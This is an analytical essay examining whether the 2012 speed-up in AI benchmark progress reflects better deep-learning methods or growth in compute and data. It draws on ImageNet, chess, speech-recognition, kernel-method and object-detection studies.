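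To build K, they divide each year's US investment in computers by the price of computing speed, which turns dollars into operations per second. They then add these purchases, I, to what remains of the existing stock:

K(t) = (1 − δ)·K(t−1) + (1 − δ/2)·I(t)

The depreciation rate δ is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. New machines depreciate at half that rate in their first year. Almost all the growth in K comes from falling prices, because spending grew much more slowly.

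L is the number of people in the United States who work as computer systems analysts or computer scientists, with no adjustment for skill. Douglas and Verstyuk defend this choice by showing that wages in these jobs have stayed a constant proportion above the average since 1970.

Both measures are much broader than AI. If AI's shares of computers and of computer scientists are constant, this doesn't affect growth in A, because a constant factor changes only A's level. But if either share rises, the extra input is counted as growth in A and looks like better methods.

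The exponents come from industry accounts for 2017. In scientific research and development services, employees' pay was about 80% of value added, which leaves 20% for capital. Douglas and Verstyuk did not estimate the exponents from their own series, partly because managers may buy more computers when research becomes more productive. A regression would then overstate the computers' contribution to that productivity. They note that capital's exponent of 0.2 may be too high, because the 20% also covers other inputs such as energy. Capital's share of the whole economy has also risen over time, so a 2017 figure may overstate its role in earlier decades.

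The only fitted number for each series is the average of log A, which sets the height of the predicted curve but not its slope.

| Series | Observations | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Aggregate benchmark index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling, Penn Treebank | 9 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet top-5 accuracy | 12 | 0.66 |

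These are good fits for a model with so little freedom, but they are weak evidence against a break. If the yearly gain in a 14-year series triples halfway through, a single straight line still explains 95% of the variation, because most of the variation is the upward trend. The ImageNet series also has at most two observations before AlexNet.

### What the benchmark index measures

The index combines results from Papers With Code, a website that collected published benchmark scores. It covers 8,858 task-dataset pairs, but only 1,106 have ten or more results. Coverage before deep learning is thin. The number of pairs did not reach 50 until 2009, the year Douglas and Verstyuk set the index to 1.

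The index's growth on a given day is the product of two factors. The first is the average proportional improvement over the previous best scores, with more weight on benchmarks that have more results. The second is the number of benchmarks that improved, divided by the number that joined the collection in the past year.

Because of the second factor, the index can speed up without faster progress on any benchmark. If researchers set records on twice as many benchmarks, while the number of new benchmarks and the average improvement stay the same, the index grows twice as fast. More researchers could produce that result without better methods.

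The first factor favours new benchmarks, where scores often start low. A rise in accuracy from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% improvement, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 12.5%. The two gains are identical in log odds. The introduction of many new, difficult benchmarks after 2012 could therefore raise the index's growth rate even if the rate of progress in log odds stayed constant.

### Can compute explain the speed-up?

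Over the full period, papers and patents double about every ten years, while the benchmark measures double every 2.5 to 3 years. Since 2012, however, patents have grown as fast as the benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that K understates the growth of AI's computing power because AI's share of all computing rose.

The growth rates fit this explanation. Doubling every ten years is growth of 0.03 orders of magnitude a year, and doubling every 2.5 to 3 years is 0.10 to 0.12, a difference of 0.07 to 0.09. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that growth in training compute rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Multiplying the extra 0.4 by the exponent of 0.2 gives 0.08, which accounts for the whole difference without any faster progress in methods.

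But a rising share of computing could hardly have supplied that much growth. With an exponent of 0.2, computing for AI would have had to grow by an extra 0.35 orders of magnitude a year to close even the smaller gap of 0.07. From 2010 to 2022, AI's share would have had to rise about 16,000-fold. Even if AI used every computer in the country by 2022, its share in 2010 would have been only 0.006%.

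Douglas and Verstyuk's own evidence points to a much smaller change. Nvidia's revenue rose sixfold relative to US computer investment over those 12 years, or 0.065 tenfold increases a year. Multiplying that by 0.2 gives an extra 0.013 a year in output, less than a fifth of the gap. Training compute for milestone systems could grow much faster because developers also put more of their computing power into single models. Concentrating it this way may well raise a benchmark record, but K should measure the field's total computing power.

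Growth in the number of AI researchers could also close the gap. If that number doubled every three years, it would add 0.08 a year, given the exponent of 0.8. Douglas and Verstyuk discuss a rising AI share of computers but hold AI's share of computer scientists constant. If each share had risen enough to close the gap on its own, the model would imply that methods were getting worse.

The result also depends on the exponent of K. With an exponent of 0.1, which is typical of the scaling laws that Douglas and Verstyuk cite, the extra training compute adds 0.04 a year and explains about half the gap. With 0.45, their figure for capital's share of the whole US economy, it adds 0.18, which is at least twice the gap.

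Most of this gap is between different measures, not between periods. Chess ratings also double every 2.5 to 3 years on Douglas and Verstyuk's scale, and their chess data start well before deep learning, so benchmark measures may simply grow faster than paper counts. Patents are better evidence of a change over time, because the same series sped up. However, Douglas and Verstyuk count patents by searching for "artificial intelligence", so the count would also rise if more applicants began to use the phrase.

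### How much compute would the ImageNet jump need?

ImageNet allows a more specific calculation. The winning errors of 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4% correspond to gains of 0.12 log odds in 2011 and 0.57 in 2012. In Erdil and Besiroglu's study of ImageNet models, each natural-log unit of compute adds 0.154. If compute alone produced the 2012 gain, it must have risen by a factor of

e^(0.572 / 0.154) ≈ 41

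To explain only the excess over the previous year's gain, it must have risen by

e^((0.572 − 0.122) / 0.154) ≈ 19

At the usual growth rate for milestone systems after 2010, compute would rise about fourfold in a year.

These factors are rough. They rise to about 100 and 40 if we include the limit that training data imposes in Erdil and Besiroglu's full model.

AlexNet's top-1 accuracy, the measure used to estimate the elasticity, was about 63%. A leading system from 2011 scored 54.3%, though not necessarily on the same test images. That gain of 0.36 log odds would require only about 10 times as much compute, or 22 times with the limit on data.

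The larger uncertainty is whether the elasticity, which comes from deep networks, also applies to hand-designed systems. If those systems gained less from compute, they would have needed even more of it to match AlexNet.

### How much compute did the earlier winners use?

A team from NEC and the University of Illinois won in 2010. They described each image with six sets of hand-designed measurements and trained 1,000 classifiers on each set, one per category. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2011) report in *Large-scale Image Classification* that computing one set took 2 to 15 seconds per image on one processor core. For 1.2 million images, that is 28 to 208 core-days per set, or about 350 to 1,070 core-days for all six.

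Training the classifiers took about as long. The team's contest slides, *ImageNet classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2010), list training times of two days on two eight-core machines for one type of measurement and seven days on three such machines for the other. There were three sets of each type, so the total is 600 core-days if these times are per set. The later paper reports that 12 eight-core machines finished all six sets within a week, which is at most 672 core-days.

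The two stages together took roughly 950 to 1,750 core-days. The processors ran at 2 GHz, and Intel server chips of the time could do at most about eight operations per cycle on each core. At full speed, the machines could therefore have done 1.3 × 10^18 to 2.4 × 10^18 operations.

The 2011 winners were Florent Perronnin and Jorge Sánchez of Xerox, according to ImageNet (2011). *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez and Perronnin, 2011) describes a closely related system. That system's error on the 2010 test images was 25.7%, almost the same as the winning entry's 25.8% on the 2011 images. It combined two types of measurement, each of which took about 3.5 days on one eight-core machine. If the cores ran at 2.53 GHz, like those the team used in 2010, the machine could have done about 1.0 × 10^17 operations in 3.5 days.

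Sánchez and colleagues note in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* that a single AlexNet network reached 83.0% on the same 2010 test images. So all three systems can be compared on one test set.

| System | Top-5 accuracy | Log odds | Operations possible at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC–Illinois, 2010 | 71.8% | 0.93 | 1.3–2.4 × 10^18 |
| Xerox, 2011 | 74.3% | 1.06 | 0.1 × 10^18 |
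| AlexNet, one network | 83.0% | 1.59 | 1.5 × 10^18 |

The share of AlexNet's lead explained by computing capacity depends on the baseline. AlexNet's graphics processors had about the same total capacity as the 2010 winner's machines, so extra capacity explains almost none of its 0.65 lead in log odds over that system. AlexNet had about 15 times the capacity of the Xerox system, which, with an elasticity of 0.154, explains 0.42 of its 0.52 lead.

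Hardware capacity is a poor measure of how many operations the older systems performed. One of the 2010 winner's feature sets had 204,800 numbers per image. Training 1,000 classifiers on 1.2 million images takes at most about six operations per number for each classifier and image, or 1.5 × 10^15 for one pass through the data. The pass took 20 hours on 18 cores, which could have done 2.1 × 10^16 operations in that time, so they ran at no more than 7% of full speed. OpenAI assumed about a third of full speed in its estimate for AlexNet.

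Part of the reason was slow storage. Sánchez and Perronnin found that reading uncompressed data was so slow that their machine could use only one of its 16 processing units on average. After they compressed the data, it could use all 16.

If the older systems ran at 7% of full speed throughout, AlexNet performed about 3 to 5 times as many operations as the 2010 winner, which explains 25% to 40% of its lead over that system. On the same assumption, AlexNet performed about 70 times as many operations as the Xerox system, more than the 30-fold increase needed to explain its whole lead over Xerox. The Xerox system could use its processors more fully after compression, so the true ratio may be closer to 15.

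AlexNet's contest entry averaged five networks, so it used more compute than these figures imply. Its total capacity was about 75 times that of the Xerox system, more than the 41-fold increase needed to explain the jump in the record. But its capacity was only 3 to 6 times that of the 2010 winner, or 15 to 27 times in operations if the older system ran at 7% of full speed. Explaining the full two-year drop in error from 28.2% to 16.4% would take an increase of about 90 times.

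### Adjustment can move the break to 2011

Oddly, applying the elasticity to the series in the table puts the largest improvement in methods in 2011, a year before deep learning won the contest. Accuracy rose by 0.13 log odds from the 2010 winner to the Xerox system, while capacity fell to between a thirteenth and a twenty-fifth of the 2010 winner's. Adjusting for that fall raises the gain to between 0.53 and 0.62, whereas the adjusted gain from the Xerox system to AlexNet is only 0.10.

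This reading of the history would be mistaken if the 2010 winner's extra compute did little for its accuracy. That is plausible, because much of the runner-up's compute that year did little for its own. *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification* (2010), by Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, lists 1,140 processor-hours for one of the system's two types of measurement. Of these, 960 went on 500 rounds of classifier training, although 50 rounds would have given nearly the same accuracy. Cutting the extra rounds would have saved about three quarters of those 1,140 hours. An adjustment that assumes the extra rounds helped as much as extra training helps a deep network would therefore subtract too much from the runner-up's accuracy.

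The same team's results also give a rare measure of how much older methods improved with roughly constant compute. Their 2010 entry had an error of 33.6%, and their published 2011 system cut this to 25.7% on the same test images. The 2010 system took 93 hours on one eight-core machine for one of its two types of measurement, or about 186 hours in total if the other took as long. The 2011 system took about 168 hours for both.

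The improvement is 0.38 log odds in about a year, with no increase in machine time. AlexNet's lead over the 2011 system was larger, but AlexNet used far more compute. The 0.38 gain overstates how fast the best methods were improving, because Sánchez and Perronnin were partly catching up with a better system from 2010 and the organisers had already published the 2010 test labels. It still shows that faster computers were not the only reason hand-designed systems improved.

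### Chess as a comparison

Chess has a much longer record of progress without deep learning. Until recently, the leading programs searched through possible moves and judged positions with hand-written rules. Elo points measure their strength, and a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year on average, while the computing power that programs used rose by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

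At that rate, growth in computing power accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, leaving less than 4 for better methods. But the regression behind the 242 points leaves out the date, so its estimate for computing power also includes gains from better programs that arrived at the same time. Deep Blue's designers used a lower figure of 200 points when they planned the machine, which would leave about 10 points a year for better methods.

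More direct comparisons show a larger role for methods. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from better algorithms, in areas including chess, were typically 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

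The more recent *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that the 2013 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. This means compute needs halved about every 19 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet models. Similarly priced processors became about eight times faster over the same period, enough to close 30% to 50% of the rating gap between the two versions. Stockfish had added a neural network by 2021, so deep learning accounts for some of the gain from better methods.

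Grace's range gives an illustrative estimate of the missing rate of progress in methods before 2012. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's coefficients and the rounded growth rates for compute, and assuming plentiful training data, compute added about 0.07 log odds of accuracy a year before 2012 and 0.21 afterwards, while methods added 0.16 afterwards. If methods contributed 50% to 100% as much as compute before 2012, they added 0.035 to 0.07 a year. Faster progress in methods would then account for about 39% to 47% of the speed-up, and faster growth in compute for the rest. This assumes that image recognition had the same balance between hardware and algorithms as Grace's six areas.

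Chess is less useful as a control for the 2012 break. If cheaper computers had sped up progress everywhere, chess ratings should also have risen faster after 2012. But the computing power of chess programs grew by only 38% a year on average, while training compute for milestone machine learning systems grew more than fourfold a year after 2010. A break in ImageNet results without one in chess ratings could reflect either deep learning or the much faster growth in machine learning compute.

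A better control would be a field where growth in computing power accelerated just as much but researchers kept their older methods. Thompson, Ge and Manso also studied Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. Go and protein folding are unsuitable because deep learning produced their recent breakthroughs. Weather prediction is a better candidate, since for decades forecasters relied on physical simulations that improved with computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso estimate that ten times as much computing power improves three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. To use forecasts as a control, an analyst would still need to show that growth in the computing power used for them accelerated around 2012 as much as it did in machine learning.

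## Did deep learning win when older methods had the same data and compute?

In speech recognition, deep networks made 7% to 32% fewer errors than the older method when both learned from the same recordings. Few experiments also matched compute. In some that nearly did, a scaled-up older method did about as well as deep networks. These experiments change the method while holding some inputs fixed, so researchers can compare methods without an elasticity or a record of earlier compute.

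### Speech recognition with the same recordings

Speech recognisers of the 2000s had several parts. An acoustic model scored how well each short slice of sound matched each possible speech sound, a hidden Markov model represented the order of the sounds, and a language model estimated which word sequences were likely. The usual acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the slices belonging to each sound as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. Deep learning at first replaced only the acoustic model, so researchers could keep most of the system the same and compare the two methods directly.

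*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) compared a deep network with the older Gaussian mixture models on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded phone calls. The word error rate was 27.4% with the mixture models and 18.5% with the deep network. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by four research groups, lists the steps between those two results.

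| Acoustic model | Training data | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 hours | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring slices of sound as extra input | 309 hours | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| The same, with corrected training labels | 309 hours | 45.1 | 18.6% |
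| The same, with most weights removed | 309 hours | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| Larger Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 hours | 102.4 | 18.6% |

The largest improvement, 6.1 points, came from replacing one hidden layer with seven. Both networks had 45.1 million parameters, so a pass through the data took roughly the same number of operations. The deep network also had a pretraining stage, in which each layer first learned to model its input without labels. But pretraining lowered the error by less than one point on this task, so depth accounts for more than five points. This is good evidence for a break in method, since neither extra data nor a larger network explains the improvement.

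The last row of the table gives the data-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's data would have to grow to match the new method. Mixtures needed 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%, so the gain is at least 2,000 / 309 ≈ 6.5. The true figure is probably higher because the larger mixture system, unlike the deep network, adapted to each speaker, processed the recordings several times and combined the results of several systems.

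A second task helps separate the effect of data from these extras. On broadcast news, researchers at IBM trained mixtures with the same procedure on 50 hours and on 430 hours, and the error fell from 18.8% to 16.0%. If error falls as a power of the number of hours, the exponent is

β = ln(18.8 / 16.0) / ln(430 / 50) ≈ 0.075

and the data-equivalent gain is

(old error / new error)^(1/β)

A deep network trained on the 50 hours reached 17.5%, a gain of only about 2.6. With the same exponent, the Switchboard result would imply a gain of about 190, or almost 60,000 hours of recordings. Two points on another task are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, but the estimate shows how much of the 6.5 may depend on the extra processing.

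The advantage of deep networks also varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Training data | Deep network | Mixtures, same data | Cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 hours | 18.5% | 27.4% | 32% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 hours | 30.4% | 36.2% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 47.6% | 52.3% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 17.5% | 18.8% | 7% |

The two smallest reductions in error came on tasks where the mixture system had been adapted to individual speakers, which the 309-hour Switchboard baseline had not. On broadcast news, three further refinements had already lowered the mixture system's error from 24.8% to 18.8%, a drop several times larger than the one the deep network then added. Part of the Switchboard gap may therefore be due to a less refined mixture system. On a fifth task, Google's voice input, the deep network trained on 5,870 hours of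 speech and had an error of 12.3%, while a mixture system trained on far more speech had an error of 16.0%.

More data did not always widen the gap. The IBM group also tried a hybrid, in which a deep network produced the measurements and mixtures modelled them. With 50 hours of data, the hybrid matched the full deep network and beat ordinary mixtures by 1.3 points, but with 430 hours it beat them by only 0.5 points. This counts somewhat against the view that deep learning won because it made better use of large datasets, although a hybrid may lose some of the benefit of a full deep network.

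None of these comparisons matched compute. According to Hinton and colleagues, researchers trained very large mixtures by splitting the work across clusters of computers. Deep networks were hard to split up like this, so researchers used graphics processors, which made training 10 to 100 times faster. Because the data were the same, extra recordings can't explain the lower error, but extra computation might.

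### Image recognition with the same training tricks

The networks that won image contests after 2012 used techniques that older systems rarely used, such as data augmentation, which creates additional examples by cropping and flipping each photograph. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) tested whether such techniques explained part of the networks' lead. They used the same augmentation with Fisher vectors, the leading hand-designed representation, and fed the Fisher vectors and the networks' features into the same kind of linear classifier.

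Their main benchmark was PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The score, mean average precision, is high when a system ranks photographs that contain an object above those that do not.

| Image representation | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, no colour | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Convolutional network, no colour | 73.6 | 77.0 |
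| Convolutional network, colour | 77.0 | 79.9 |

Augmentation improved both methods by about three points, so it does not explain the gap. Colour explains about three points of the gap, because the best Fisher vectors used only brightness patterns. Deep learning still leads by nine points when neither method uses colour. Adding colour to the augmented Fisher vectors made almost no difference.

The network did not win by describing each image in more detail either. A version that summarised an image in 128 numbers scored 78.6, while the best Fisher vectors used about 84,000.

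But the network had about 240 times as many training images. It learned its features from 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs before it saw any from PASCAL, while the Fisher vector system learned only from the roughly 5,000 PASCAL training images. Chatfield and colleagues did not train a network on the PASCAL images alone, so the nine-point gap reflects both a better method and outside data. The 2012 ImageNet contest is the better comparison on equal data, although compute there may have been very unequal.

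Compute was unequal here too, and which method used more depends on the stage. Training the networks took between five days and three weeks on one graphics processor. Once trained, the medium-sized network needed about 2.4 seconds per image on a single processor core, compared with 120 seconds for Fisher vectors. For 10,000 images, that is about 7 hours compared with 14 days. If only the compute used to process the benchmark is counted, the older method lost despite using 50 times as much.

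### An old network with new techniques

In a different kind of experiment, researchers keep an old network and replace the techniques used to train it. Andrej Karpathy did this in a 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets*, with a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits in postal codes. That network was an early practical example of end-to-end training with backpropagation. Researchers had tuned some of the weights in some earlier networks by hand, according to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks based on the post.

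The 1989 network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images. The original data seem to be lost, so Karpathy substituted shrunken digits from MNIST, a later and larger benchmark. His reproduction of the network, using the 1989 methods, had a test error of 4.09%, compared with 5.00% in the original paper. He then added modern techniques one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Training images | Passes through the data | Test error |
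|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern error measure for classification | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, which stops the network from relying too much on any of them. Together, the changes removed 61% of the errors. The test set had only 2,007 images, so differences of less than a point between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the overall fall of 2.5 points is too large for that.

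The improvement needed no new labelled images and no larger network, but it did need more compute, because going from 23 passes to 80 made training about 3.5 times as long. Karpathy found that more passes did not substantially help the original setup, so the extra compute was useful only in combination with the new techniques. On the 1989 workstation, training would have taken almost 12 days instead of 3, so LeCun's group could have trained the improved network on their own computer if they had known the new techniques.

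Finding the techniques on the workstation would have been much harder, because a hundred trial runs of the original network, at three days each, would have taken 300 days. Karpathy's laptop finished a run in 90 seconds, so it could do a hundred in two and a half hours. Faster computers may therefore have helped researchers find the techniques, even though using them took little computation.

More data also helped, but less. With the 1989 methods and 50,000 training images, about seven times the original number, the error fell by a third, to 2.74%. That run also made 100 passes over the data, so it took about 30 times as much computation as the original. Adding the modern techniques to the larger dataset lowered the error to 1.25%.

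In log odds, the techniques improved results by 0.97 with the small dataset and 0.80 with the large one. The gain shrank partly because shifting the images has some of the same effect as collecting more of them. On this task, better techniques helped more than a sevenfold increase in data did, which favours the view that methods mattered most. However, the experiment compares an early neural network with a better-trained one, so it measures progress within neural networks and provides little evidence about their advantage over hand-designed systems.

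### An old technique with more compute

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) kept the training algorithm of the 1980s and gave it far more computation. They tested it on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

By then, the best results on MNIST came from increasingly complicated systems, such as convolutional networks with several stages of training. Cireşan and colleagues used plain networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, with no convolution and no pretraining. Their best network had an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, and a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons had reached 0.70% in 2003.

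| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The largest network had about 19 times as many weights as the one from 2003. Training it took almost five days on a graphics processor that ran the main calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without that speed-up, it would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

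The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error of 0.35% means 35 wrong digits, only four fewer than the previous best, and chance alone would typically move such a count by about six. The comparison with the 2003 network is more convincing, because the error halved. Among the networks with two to five hidden layers, a fivefold increase in training time went with a gain of 0.34 log odds. This is equivalent to about 0.49 for a tenfold increase, somewhat above the 0.355 that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for ImageNet models. The nine-layer network trained for nearly as long as the best one but did worse, so shape mattered as well as size.

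Cireşan and colleagues also needed many more training examples than the benchmark supplied. Before every pass, they slightly rotated, stretched and bent all the digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They took the bending technique, which uses computation to create additional data, from the 2003 work.

The timing fits well with the explanation that greater inputs, in this case computing power, broke the record. Until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its graphics processors, programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on such chips. In 2010, an algorithm from the 1980s broke the record. The following year, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* reported that groups of deep neural networks, with each network given differently processed images, beat every earlier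 published method.

 By then, according to that 2011 paper, graphics processors trained large networks more than 50 times as fast as standard processors.

### Older methods with more compute

If deep learning won mainly because it had more data and compute, an older method should do about as well once researchers scale it up. Kernel methods are a natural candidate because they were among the leading approaches before deep learning. The best known is the support vector machine. A kernel method compares examples using a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, instead of learning its own features. The standard version stores the similarity of every pair of training examples, which would be about 56 trillion numbers for a speech dataset with 7.5 million examples.

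Lu, May and colleagues (2014), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods to Be As Good As Deep Neural Nets*, avoided this with an approximation from 2007. It replaces the table of similarities with a long list of random features, each of the form

feature = cos(ω·x + b)

Here x is the input, and ω and b are random numbers that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the weights that connect the features to the answers. The result resembles a neural network with one very wide, untrained hidden layer, so comparing it with a deep network tests how much the learned layers contribute.

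| Task | Best kernel model, test error | Best deep network, test error |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.85% | 0.69% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Bengali speech, 20 hours | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| Cantonese speech, 20 hours | 65.7% | 66.3% |

Kernel models and deep networks each won two of the four tasks, all by small margins. Lu and colleagues also report training times on the same graphics processor, so this is one of the few comparisons that nearly match both data and compute. A kernel model with 25,000 features trained in less than 5 hours, while a competitive deep network took about 4.7 hours plus 12 hours of pretraining. The best kernel models for speech had six to eight times as many features, which would take roughly 30 to 40 hours of processor time, about twice the deep network's total.

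These results favour the view that inputs explain the break, but the deep networks tested were not the strongest available. On MNIST, the deep network's error of 0.69% was about twice the 0.35% that Cireşan and colleagues had reached four years earlier, also with a plain network and deformed images. The kernel model's error was higher still. On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues left out convolutional networks because such networks have knowledge about images built into their design, though they acknowledge that these networks do significantly better. AlexNet was a convolutional network, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a kernel method could have won the ImageNet contest with enough compute.

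A follow-up shows that scale was not enough for speech either. May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, compared the two methods on four speech datasets. The kernel models often predicted individual slices of sound about as well as deep networks did, but the deep networks generally recognised words better, sometimes by a wide margin. The kernel models became comparable only after three changes:

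- **Feature selection:** the program repeatedly drew random features and kept the most useful ones.
- **Stopping rule:** training ended according to measures that track word errors more closely.
- **Bottleneck:** a narrow linear layer reduced the number of weights, a technique first developed for deep networks.

By 2017, an older approach could match deep networks on these tasks, but it used newer methods as well as more compute. The deep networks it was compared with also used a training procedure from 2011. The results weaken the claim that learned layers were necessary for speech tasks, but they don't show that more data and compute alone would have produced the same progress around 2012.

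### Older methods with more data

Results on the PASCAL object-detection benchmark had improved for years, but the training sets had grown at the same time, a problem much like the one in the ImageNet record. To isolate the effect of more data, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015, *Do We Need More Training Data?*) collected about 81,000 labelled objects in 11 categories, compared with about 6,200 in the standard set, and trained older detectors on increasing amounts of data.

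These detectors used templates, patterns of edge directions that a program slides across an image. A detector could have several templates for one object, such as one for the front of a bus and another for its side. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then nearly levelled off at about 100 examples per template and 10 templates per object, though it was still rising slowly on a logarithmic scale. Zhu and colleagues extended the steepest of the 11 curves, the one for motorbikes, and calculated that the detector would need 10¹² examples to reach an average precision of 95%.

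The measurements of edge directions were not the main limit on performance. For faces, ordinary templates reached 76% with 900 examples, while a detector built from movable parts reached 91% with fewer than 200, using the same kind of measurements. By extrapolation, the templates would have needed about 10¹⁰ faces to match it. The comparison favored the parts-based detector, because people had marked facial landmarks in its training images. A version trained without these marks reached 79% on faces. On buses, this kind of detector reached 63%, compared with 56% for templates.

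Extrapolating from hundreds of examples to billions is too uncertain to give a meaningful data-equivalent gain. The evidence that performance levelled off as data grew is much stronger, and it counts against attributing the 2012 break to greater inputs. If other hand-designed systems responded to data in the same way, ImageNet's size could have improved the record only once researchers had a method able to use it. Zhu and colleagues did not test deep networks, but they expected the largest gains to come from better representations and learning algorithms that use large datasets efficiently.

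### Why equal inputs are hard to arrange

Two methods can use the same amount of compute by one measure and very different amounts by another. Gaussian mixtures run well on a cluster of ordinary processors and deep networks on a graphics processor, so giving both the same number of hours on a graphics processor favours the network. Counting operations instead ignores that some methods leave most of a machine idle, as the ImageNet winner of 2010 seems to have done.

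Counting the compute used for tuning can also reverse a comparison. Lu and colleagues had only a few settings to choose for a kernel model, mainly the kernel width and the training step size. They say that researchers commonly pick the best deep network from hundreds or thousands of candidates, and that kernel models needed at least ten times fewer trials. Two methods whose final training runs use the same compute may therefore differ greatly in total compute.

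The two methods also differ in the compute they need to recognise speech. A mixture system can skip most of its parameters for each slice of sound, but a deep network uses nearly all of them. Hinton and colleagues report that a deep network at first needed 1.6 seconds to recognise one second of speech, too slow for live use. Storing the weights less precisely and using special processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds, and a graphics processor cut it to 0.066. An equal-compute test that included recognition would therefore have given a different result before these changes than after them.

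The comparison also depends on how much data both methods get. Templates might compete well with a large network at 100 examples per object and fall far behind at 1,000. Zhu and colleagues found that standard detection software sometimes got worse with more data because its default protection against overfitting was set for small datasets. They had to adjust that setting for each amount of data. Without the adjustment, the older method would have looked worse than it was.

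Even when a deep network for speech was trained on the same recordings as an older mixture system, it indirectly used some of the data and computation that had gone into the older method. Training the network required a label for the sound in each slice of audio, and an existing mixture system supplied those labels. For the YouTube task, the system that labelled the 1,400 hours had itself learned from a much larger collection.

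## Should compute be controlled for if deep learning caused its growth?

An analyst should control for compute to measure what deep learning adds at a fixed level of compute, but not to measure its total effect on the records. Companies and researchers bought more compute partly because deep learning worked, so controlling for compute would remove part of that effect. The choice matters most for the years after 2012, because AlexNet's team trained its network before anyone knew it would win, so the contest result cannot have caused the compute behind the 2012 jump.

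### Three explanations for the growth of compute

One explanation, in line with Sutton's essay, is that cheaper hardware made deep learning work. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a distinction between algorithms that are better at any scale and those adapted to new hardware. An algorithm with a large fixed overhead may become the best choice only when computers can handle very large problems. In this explanation, cheaper hardware caused both the growth in compute and the change of method.

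Another explanation is that deep learning's success increased spending on compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an economic feedback loop: more capable systems earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more training compute, and the added compute makes the next systems more capable. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within individual AI companies.

Finally, large labelled datasets may have raised both compute and the records. ImageNet had enough examples for large networks to do well, which gave researchers a reason to train networks too big for earlier datasets. Deep learning's success did not cause ImageNet. According to Understanding AI, Li's group was hardly thinking about neural networks when it built the dataset, and many colleagues doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so many images.

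The adjusted break means something different under each explanation. In the earlier invented example, the record's yearly gain rose by 0.30 log odds after 2012, and 0.16 remained after adjustment for compute with an elasticity of 0.355.

| Explanation | What the raw break of 0.30 measures | What the adjusted break of 0.16 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware made deep learning work | Hardware and deep learning together | Deep learning's advantage at a given amount of compute |
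| Deep learning attracted compute | Deep learning's total effect | The part of that effect that did not come through compute |
| Large datasets raised both | Datasets and deep learning together | Deep learning's advantage, plus any effect of data that did not come through compute |

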